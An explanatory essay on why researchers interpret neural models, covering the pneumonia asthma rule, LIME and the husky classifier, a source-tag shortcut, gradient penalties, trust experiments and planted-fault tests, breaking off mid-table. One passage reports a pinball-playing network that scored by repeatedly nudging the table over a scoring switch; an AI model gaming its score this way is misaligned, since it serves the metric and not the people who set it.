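# Fairness, trustworthiness and faithfulness as reasons to interpret neural models

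## Three reasons to interpret a neural model

A neural network is a computer model that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it, a few hundred in the 1990s and often billions now) until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Interpretability methods explain what a model has learned, or why it gave a particular output, in terms a person can understand. Researchers usually justify this work by citing a property that people want the model to have, called a desideratum (plural desiderata). Three desiderata come up constantly. People want to know whether a model encodes stereotypes, whether it will work well on data it has not seen, and whether it is right for the right reasons. An old case from medicine involves all three.

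### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective HealthCare project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is more comfortable for mildly ill patients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, using 9,847 patients for training and the other 4,352 for testing. The records held 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. One model was a neural network with about 600 weights. Another came from a rule learner, a program that produces rules like "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict survival".

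*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule learner found, in one of the project's datasets, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, the opposite of what doctors believe. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account, says that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors decided that it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below average. Caruana's slides for a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), add that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to admit would send asthma patients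 home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The neural network was the project's most accurate model. On one dataset it reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors. (AUC measures how well a model ranks the patients who died above those who survived; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) On the other dataset its lead was only about 0.02, which fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that the error rates of their eight models all lay within one percentage point of each other.

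The team decided against using the network on patients anyway. They knew they could fix the asthma problem by retraining without the asthma patients, dropping the asthma variable, or changing the labels, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive care, in which case the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So the team used logistic regression instead. It had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

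This story is limited as evidence because nobody looked inside the network. Caruana and colleagues inferred that it had learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had found the pattern in the same kind of data. That is a good inference, but it means that a favourite example used to argue for interpreting neural networks relies on reading a different model. The story is also a recollection from two decades later (Caruana was on the original team), and the project's papers from the 1990s list asthma as a variable without reporting the rule.

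The project's researchers also knew about the underlying danger in general terms. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that their database contained only hospital patients, so any model learned from it relies on the assumption that people who do well in hospital would do no worse at home. The rule identified a specific group of patients for whom that assumption was dangerous.

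There is some later evidence that the team was right to fear further patterns. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a newer kind of model, built so that a person can look at every part of it. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (death or survival), each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, each fⱼ is a curve that turns that fact into a risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. β₀ is the baseline, and g converts the predicted probability into the scale on which the scores add up. Because the scores are added, anyone can plot the 46 single curves and the 10 selected pairs and see what each contributes. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death,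 which nobody in the original project had noticed. The paper suggests the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but leaves it for others to confirm before anyone edits those curves.

### Fairness, trustworthiness and faithfulness

Jumelet (2024) gives all three reasons in the introduction to *Finding Structure in Language Models*, a doctoral thesis about what language models (networks that learn to predict the next word of a text) learn about grammar. Jumelet writes that to ensure fairness, we need to know whether and how a model encodes stereotypical biases. To guarantee trustworthiness, we need to know whether it behaves robustly on unseen data. To ensure faithfulness, we need to check that it bases its decisions on the right rationale and is not "right for the wrong reasons". Jumelet is summarising reasons that many researchers give, though the thesis itself pursues interpretability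 mainly for scientific reasons. Each of the three applies to the pneumonia case a little differently.

Fairness fits the asthma example least neatly, because asthma is not a stereotype and is not usually a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender or religion that should not sway a decision. The harm would still have looked much like discrimination, since one group of patients would have received worse care because of what the model predicted about them. Researchers define fairness in two broad ways. Group fairness requires a model to treat groups comparably. For instance, of the patients who would die if sent home, the model should miss no larger a share among people with asthma than among everyone else. Individual fairness requires the same prediction for any two patients who are alike in every way that matters to the decision. Researchers cannot use the hospital records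 to check either kind of fairness for asthma patients, because nobody knows how those patients would have fared at home.

The pneumonia example fits trustworthiness much better. A trustworthy model, in the sense used here, keeps performing well under distribution shift, when new data differs from its training data. The pneumonia models would have caused such a shift themselves. If a hospital sent asthma patients home based on a model's predictions, those patients would no longer get intensive care, and the pattern the model learned would no longer hold. If anything, the asthma pattern would have improved the model's score on held-out patients, and such a test cannot reveal the problem because the held-out patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care.

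The third reason is faithfulness, better called having the right reasons, which means that the model should base its output on evidence relevant to the task. The usual problem is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Asthma differs because it does have a real connection to pneumonia, and the pattern was true of the data. A model is right to treat asthma as a good sign when predicting who will die given the care that hospitals now provide, but using asthma the same way to decide who can safely stay at home could kill people. Inspecting a model therefore can't show whether its reasons are right unless we know what the prediction is for.

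"Faithfulness" also has a second meaning, which Jumelet flags, and mixing up the two causes a lot of confusion. In this sense, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what the model's output depended on. If a tool reports that the network rated a patient as low-risk because of her asthma, and it did, the explanation is faithful even though the model's reasons are bad. If the tool instead attributes the rating to her normal breathing rate, when the network actually relied on her asthma, the explanation is unfaithful but plausible, meaning that it looks convincing to a person. Doctors would accept it, and the faulty model would go into use. Jumelet notes that if researchers already knew a model's inner workings well enough to check an explanation against them, they would hardly need the explanation. Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness in this sense.

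### Where the reasons come from

Jumelet cites two older papers for these desiderata. The earlier is Lipton (2016), *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which is a good deal more sceptical than most of the work that cites it. Lipton observed that many papers declared their models interpretable without defining the word or saying what it was good for, and went through the literature to find out what people actually wanted. The answer was five things:

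- trust;
- causality, in the sense of hypotheses about cause and effect in the world, which scientists could then test;
- transferability, meaning that the model still works when conditions change, or when its own use changes them (Lipton puts the asthma example here);
- informativeness, meaning that the model gives a human decision-maker something useful beyond the bare output;
- fair and ethical decision-making.

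On Lipton's account, the reasons on the list have a common origin. People demand interpretability when the formal goal of training, a good score on a test set, differs from what matters in real use. The usual scores are calculated only from the model's predictions and the correct answers, so someone who has seen the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something that the score leaves out. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write "ethical" as a function for a computer to maximise.

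Jumelet takes fairness directly from this list, and trustworthiness is roughly Lipton's transferability. The list has no separate entry for being right for the right reasons, but the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives an example of a model that fails at this. If the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs, a classifier may learn to call every orange thing a basketball, and it will still score well on held-out pictures from the same set.

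Lipton considers three senses of trust. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then sufficient accuracy justifies it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, people may trust a model more when they understand it, even if the understanding serves no purpose. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Nothing is lost by relying on a model that errs only where people also err, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need supervision. This is a reason to distinguish trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model. An explanation can raise trust without improving the model, which is harmful when the model is bad.

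European law gives another reason to interpret models. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to an automated credit decision is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a similar right for decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 EU amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that classify a system as high-risk, to December 2027 at the earliest, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

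Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined Lipton's mismatch more exactly. They concede that many systems, such as those that sort letters by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes do little damage or because people have studied the problem and tested the system so thoroughly that they accept its decisions. They argue that the need for explanation comes from an "incompleteness" in the problem formalization. Something that matters is missing from the mathematical statement of the task, so the computer cannot optimise for it and the score cannot measure it.

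They distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and calculate with it. The pneumonia data have both problems. The model of Caruana and colleagues is uncertain about patients over 95, with wide error bars, because the data include very few of them, and more records of such patients would narrow the error bars. The asthma problem is incompleteness, because the records do not show what happens to asthma patients without intensive care, and the error bars do not reflect this gap. More records of the same sort would not help, and in any case Cooper and colleagues found that their network's error hardly fell beyond about 3,000 training cases. Filling the gap would require different data, and the ideal experiment, sending patients home at random to see who dies, is plainly unethical.

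The same paper concedes that where researchers can write a desideratum as a formula, as they can for some kinds of fairness and privacy, they can measure it directly and don't need interpretability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, gives the standard argument for still counting fairness as a reason. Fairness metrics often require a finite list of protected attributes, and any such list will probably leave something out. The asthma patients are a decent example, since an auditor checking for race, gender and religion would have found nothing wrong.

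Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked how to judge whether an explanation method is good, since most researchers seemed to rely on recognizing a good one when they saw it. They proposed three levels of evaluation.

The most demanding level uses real people on the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and researchers measure whether the explanations help them catch more errors. The comparison should include explanations written by other people, since a tool is of little use if it helps less than a colleague's note. A less demanding level uses real people on a simplified task. Volunteers might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The least demanding level replaces people with a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model. According to the paper,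 this is appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something useful.

By this standard the asthma story is a real-task anecdote. Doctors looked at an actual rule and spotted a real danger, but there was no comparison group, and no one measured whether patients ended up better off. According to Madsen and colleagues, researchers who study language models rarely carry out real-task evaluations, because each one takes so much time and applies to only one use.

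### The argument in three premises

Neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim set out their case as a step-by-step argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. Behavioural tests, which feed a model inputs and score its outputs, leave an important question about the model open.
2. An interpretability tool shows what the model's output depends on.
3. Someone can act on what the tool shows.

If all three hold, interpreting the model helps with fairness, trustworthiness or right reasons in a way that testing alone did not; otherwise, the justification fails for that case. The conclusion applies to a particular tool, model and question, so success with one model may not carry over to the next.

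The pneumonia case supports Premise 1 less well than the usual telling suggests. The held-out test missed the problem, but someone could have switched the asthma entry in each patient's record from "yes" to "no" and checked whether the network's predicted risk went up. Doing this for all 46 variables would have been easy, and it would very likely have revealed the asthma pattern. Testing all 1,035 pairs of variables is harder, and testing larger combinations soon becomes infeasible. Premise 1 is strongest for models that read text or images, because they have no short list of meaningful entries to switch, so the tester has to suspect a particular problem before testing for it.

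Premise 2 failed completely for the network, since the team had no tool that could read it, and held only partly for the rule learner. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules each, and when rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up their strengths to decide. Someone who reads one alarming rule therefore knows that the model contains it, but not how much it changes the prediction for any given patient. Lipton argues more generally that an unwieldy enough list of rules is no more transparent than a compact neural network.

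For asthma, premise 3 held because the doctors happened to know why those patients survived and the team could change one weight in the logistic regression. It held less well for chest pain and chronic lung disease, where the newer model showed the pattern just as clearly but nobody yet had the medical facts to decide whether to remove it.

### The main families of tools

Some models are readable by design, like the rule lists and the sum of curves above, and some researchers think that high-stakes decisions should use only these. Most work on neural networks relies instead on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. This doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that critics often say the explanations are false.

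Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, often by removing that part or replacing it with something neutral and measuring how the output changes. In Jumelet's example sentence, the plural "keys" pushes a language model towards a plural verb, while "cabinet" pushes it away from one. Switching the asthma entry is also a crude form of attribution, so testing a model and interpreting it are not sharply distinct. Different attribution methods often disagree about the same output, and it is hard to tell which to believe.

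A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a network's activations. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers use ablation, in which they remove or neutralise the relevant part of the activations and see whether the output changes.

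Concept methods estimate how much an idea that a person has chosen, such as the genre of a film, matters to a whole class of outputs. These explanations are closer to the terms people use when they argue about fairness or medicine than scores for single words or pixels are. However, the researcher must first think of the concept and usually collect examples of it.

Researchers use the most fine-grained tools to look for the working parts of the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a small number of active features, many of which a person can label. Circuit researchers look for the small set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. Jumelet lists circuits they have found for comparing numbers and for gender bias.

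A model can encode a stereotype without using it, which is a problem especially when the goal is fairness. Jumelet's first reason to interpret a model is to find out whether it encodes stereotypes, and a probe can show that. But a loan applicant or a patient is affected only if the model also uses them.

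## Image classifiers that relied on snow and on a watermark

Two examples from image recognition did much to make the right-reasons argument persuasive. In one, from 2016, a classifier misclassified a husky as a wolf because there was snow behind it. In the other, from 2019, a classifier recognised photos of horses by a copyright notice in the corner. Both classifiers are simple by today's standards, but the examples provide more direct evidence than the asthma story, because the researchers examined the faulty model itself and showed that it used the bad signal, instead of inferring this from a different model.

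### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used the husky to demonstrate a feature-attribution method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It explains one prediction at a time, and it works on any model, because it only needs to feed the model inputs and read the outputs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photo they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
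2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces removed. In a photo, a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is high if the copy is close to the original and low if most of the pieces are gone.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the pieces present, so that errors on high-weight copies count most.
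6. Show the person the pieces with the largest numbers in the formula.

In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

f is the model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which pieces the copy still has. L adds up the formula's squared errors, each multiplied by the copy's weight, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than K pieces, which keeps every explanation short.

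Suppose a photo of a husky has only two patches, the animal and the snow. Each can be shown or greyed out, so the photo has four versions. If D is the number of grey patches and we choose σ so that one grey patch halves the weight, two grey patches reduce the weight to a sixteenth of its full value.

| Version of the photo | Model's probability of "wolf" | Weight | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
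| Original | 0.91 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Animal greyed out | 0.83 | 1/2 | 0.85 |
| Snow greyed out | 0.13 | 1/2 | 0.15 |
| Both greyed out | 0.26 | 1/16 | 0.10 |

The best-fitting formula is 0.10 + 0.05 × animal + 0.75 × snow, so LIME would highlight the snow. The formula is nearly exact for the original photo and wrong by 0.16 for the blank one, which gets very little weight. If all four versions had equal weight, the snow's coefficient would be 0.675 and the animal's −0.025, so the animal would look like slight evidence against a wolf. The explanation therefore depends partly on the chosen weighting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns more generally that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

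Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether LIME's explanations were faithful. They took models simple enough to read directly, which used at most ten words for any prediction, and counted how many of those words LIME identified. On average, it identified more than 90%. They also acknowledged cases where the method must fail. If a model labels every sepia photo "retro", no selection of patches can explain the prediction, because no single patch is responsible. If the model's output changes in a complicated way even for tiny changes to the input, no simple formula will describe it faithfully.

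### The wolf and husky study

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception, a Google image network. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow (or a light background at the bottom) and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

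The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photos with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

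After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3 out of 27, and the number who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25. Only two students didn't mention the snow, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier did.

This is a large change, but its cause is unclear. All the students saw a bad classifier, so the results don't show whether they became better judges or only more suspicious of everything. The study also had no control group that looked at the photos again without explanations. A second look alone might have helped, since 12 students had already suspected the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They also planted the fault themselves, and a fault that nobody has thought of is harder to find.

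A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because the fault was an accident. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from online discussion groups, to train a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

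To see how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages for each class. The classifier got only 57.3% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words by hand, got 69.0%. But on the original held-out posts, the second scored 88.6% and the first 94.0%, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

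People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, could usually pick the better classifier after seeing explanations for a few posts. A cruder method that removes the most influential words one at a time also helped them do this, but LIME worked better. In another experiment, non-experts used LIME's explanations to mark words for deletion. After three rounds, which together took each chain of participants just under 11 minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. All three premises of the argument for interpretability hold here: the held-out test did not reveal the problem, LIME showed what the classifier relied on, and people without special training used that information to improve it.

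### The horse classifier and the source tag

Researchers often call this kind of fault a "Clever Hans" effect. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was really reading his questioners' faces, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained to recognise images and then trained further for this task. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small visual patterns in different regions of the photo and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. The network was better overall, but the two were almost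 level on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a model ranks photos with horses above photos without them.

To explain the predictions, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. Unlike LIME, this method needs access to the model's internals. It starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it:

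Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is unit j's share, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributed to unit j. At the end, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the output score. The researchers can draw these shares as a heatmap over the photo.

The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a line of text giving the photo's copyright. About a fifth of the horse photos in the benchmark had such tags, and nobody had noticed them in almost a decade of use.

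The researchers then edited photos to check this. When they cut the tag out of a horse photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, since they show what the output depends on even if the heatmap method is imperfect. The classifier's design helps explain its reliance on the tag. It summarises each quarter of a photo separately, so a tag that always sits in the same corner gets its own inputs. The classifier similarly recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the photo, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

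The model that used the tag was therefore not a neural network, and the neural network in the same study did not use it. The husky example has a similar weakness, because a logistic regression classified the images using inputs from a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a fault in their neural network, but they needed a different technique to find it.

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts heatmaps into groups. They compute a heatmap for every photo of one kind of object, shrink the heatmaps to the same size, and run a clustering algorithm that groups similar ones. The algorithm also indicates how many clearly separate groups there are, and a person then looks at those few groups. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photos fell into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in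 one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the other two, one of upright photos and one of wide photos. The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so this was a check that the clustering worked.

The clustering also revealed that the network had learned to use padding as evidence of an aeroplane. The network only accepted square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photo by repeating the pixels at its border. Aeroplane photos mostly have sky at the edges, so their padding formed smooth blue bands. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand and missed the network's reliance on padding. A person with an accurate explanation of each prediction can still overlook a pattern that only becomes obvious across hundreds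 of them.

Anyone who had covered each corner of the horse photos in turn would have found the tag without access to the model's internals. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they conclude that the tag went unnoticed for so long is clear evidence that analysing a model from observations alone "does not work". But nobody had a reason to try covering the corners, and the ordinary test could not reveal the problem because the test photos carried the same tags.

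Their paper also describes a model whose behaviour is less clearly wrong. A network trained to play a pinball video game reached scores beyond human level, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers at all. It repeatedly nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch. The researchers grant that this was a rational way to maximise the score, and the game's rules allowed it. A real pinball table would register a tilt after a few strong shoves and end the turn. As in the asthma example, whether the model's reasons are right depends on what people want to use it for.

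### Training a model to have the right reasons

Once researchers know about a source tag, they can crop it out. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a more general fix in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their method penalises the model during training for relying on features that a person has marked as irrelevant.

The method uses gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to an input feature measures how much the output would change if that feature changed slightly. Training then minimises this loss:

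L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log(ŷₙₖ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log(ŷₙₖ))² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for that class. The middle term is new and penalizes the model whenever its output is sensitive to a feature that someone has marked as irrelevant. Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j is marked for example n, and 0 otherwise. The last term is standard and keeps the weights θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

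The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding a small grey square to a random corner of each. In the training images the shade of grey indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on a version of the test without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to the level of the version without squares.

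They got a similar result with medical data. They attached four measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours so that the flower measurements predicted the diagnosis. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. Removing them made almost no difference to the accuracy of a network trained with the penalty.

Someone has to fill in A, though. This is easy for four columns in a table, but for the husky photos it would mean outlining the snow in each one. On a set of simple coloured images, however, marking about 5% of the examples was enough to make the network switch from one rule to another, and 50 examples (0.2%) were enough when every training batch included marked examples. The person must still know what to mark, so this method fixes a fault that someone has already found through an explanation or expert knowledge.

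Ross and colleagues also tried a method without marks. They trained a network, identified the features it was most sensitive to, trained another network that had to avoid those features, and repeated the process. This produced several accurate models that relied on different evidence, and an expert could choose among them. On the digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last repetition the networks had in some cases gone back to using the grey squares.

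The repair also assumes that gradients faithfully explain what the model uses. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero when the model is very sure of its answer, so a small gradient doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Another difficulty is that the penalty only trains a model to ignore a feature, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia project wanted asthma to count as a danger. Ross and colleagues left to future work penalties that specify the direction of a feature's effect.

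A more recent method needs no marks. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, measure how strong a reason a neuron's activations are for a statement such as "this image shows a 3". They divide the odds of the statement given the activations by its odds beforehand, then take half the logarithm of the result. During training, they add a penalty that is large when the output neuron for a label is a weak reason for that label.

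The researchers trained two copies of a small digit-reading network, one with this penalty and one without, and both got more than 99% of ordinary test images right. They then added noise designed to mislead the networks. At a moderate noise level, the network with the penalty got 78.6% right and the other got 69.9%. At a higher level, the scores were 44.6% and 27.1%. They tested only one kind of attack and did not compare the method with established defences. A variant of the penalty made the network's explanations more faithful but did not improve robustness.

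Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained networks to predict from census data whether people in Alabama earned more than a set threshold, with a penalty for treating the sexes differently. At $25,000, the penalty improved the measure it was designed to improve and left accuracy unchanged. At $50,000, the networks with and without the penalty were both perfect on that measure, but the one with the penalty did better on disparate impact, a standard comparison of how often each group gets the favourable prediction.

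These results are useful, but "reasons" has a weaker meaning here than in the work of Ross and colleagues. The digit penalty depends only on the network's outputs and the correct labels, not on which pixels produced those outputs. A network that relied on the grey squares would therefore still satisfy it on the training images.

### Whether explanations correct people's trust

In the husky study, explanations seemed to make the students' trust match the classifier's quality. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a related claim much more thoroughly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 participants across four experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

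Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The explanation was certain to be faithful because the formula was the model.

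People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers also included apartments that the model got badly wrong. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, both in the first experiment and in a second that used prices closer to the American average.

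The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, the harmful effect came back, but it essentially disappeared among people who got a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the formula gave people so much to look at that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual.

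These results are compatible with Ribeiro and colleagues' findings because the participants had different tasks. The students judged whether a classifier was any good, while the people pricing apartments decided one case after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they designed the unusual apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. The explanation therefore worked very well for someone auditing the model but not for lay users who got it with every prediction, although doctors or data scientists might do better.

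*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People who got AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by about half a standard deviation, but better than people who got only the predictions by just 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). This second difference was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with the highest. No type of explanation was reliably better than the others.

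Haag measured how often people made the right decision, which is not quite the same as whether they relied on the AI appropriately. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that made people accept more good and bad advice alike could leave their accuracy unchanged. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), recent evidence suggests that explanations support appropriate reliance only when people engage with them enough to check the AI's decision. The husky photos made checking unusually easy, since anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf.

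## Blind tests: finding a fault that nobody has named

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained their wolf classifier to rely on snow, so they knew what a good explanation should highlight. An engineer who checks a model before a hospital starts using it rarely knows what fault to look for. If she already suspected that the model was relying on a hospital's tag on the X-rays, she could cover the tag and see whether the output changed, and she would hardly need an interpretability tool. The tools would be most valuable for faults that nobody has thought of. Researchers can test whether a tool helps people find such faults by planting one in a model and asking someone who doesn't know about it to judge the model with the tool's help.

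### Planting a fault in an X-ray model

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on three image tasks. In the first, a network trained on 12,282 images sorts X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth, from infancy to post-puberty. In the second, a network trained on 5,778 images grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4. In the third, a network tells ten breeds of dog apart.

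The researchers added a spurious signal to the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty hands. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. A person can easily see the tag and the stripes but will probably overlook the blur.

Adding a signal doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so they checked each model with a spurious score:

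SC = P(model predicts class j after the signal is added | it did not predict j before)

Suppose a model places 100 untagged X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty. If pasting the tag onto them moves 90 into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The score is a simple and very good behavioural test, but calculating it requires knowing the signal.

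They then compared the explanations of spurious and normal models in three ways:

- The known-signal measure takes an image that contains the signal and compares the spurious model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes a clean image and compares the two models' explanations of it. A high value is bad, because someone looking only at ordinary images would see nothing odd about the spurious model.
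- The false-alarm measure takes an image that contains the signal and again compares the two models' explanations. A high value is bad, because the tool would make a sound model look faulty.

For heatmaps, "compares" means calculating the structural similarity index, which scores how alike two pictures look. As a rough guide, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

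### What the explanations revealed

The researchers tested four heatmap methods, all based on gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive contributions as it works back through the network. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
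|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
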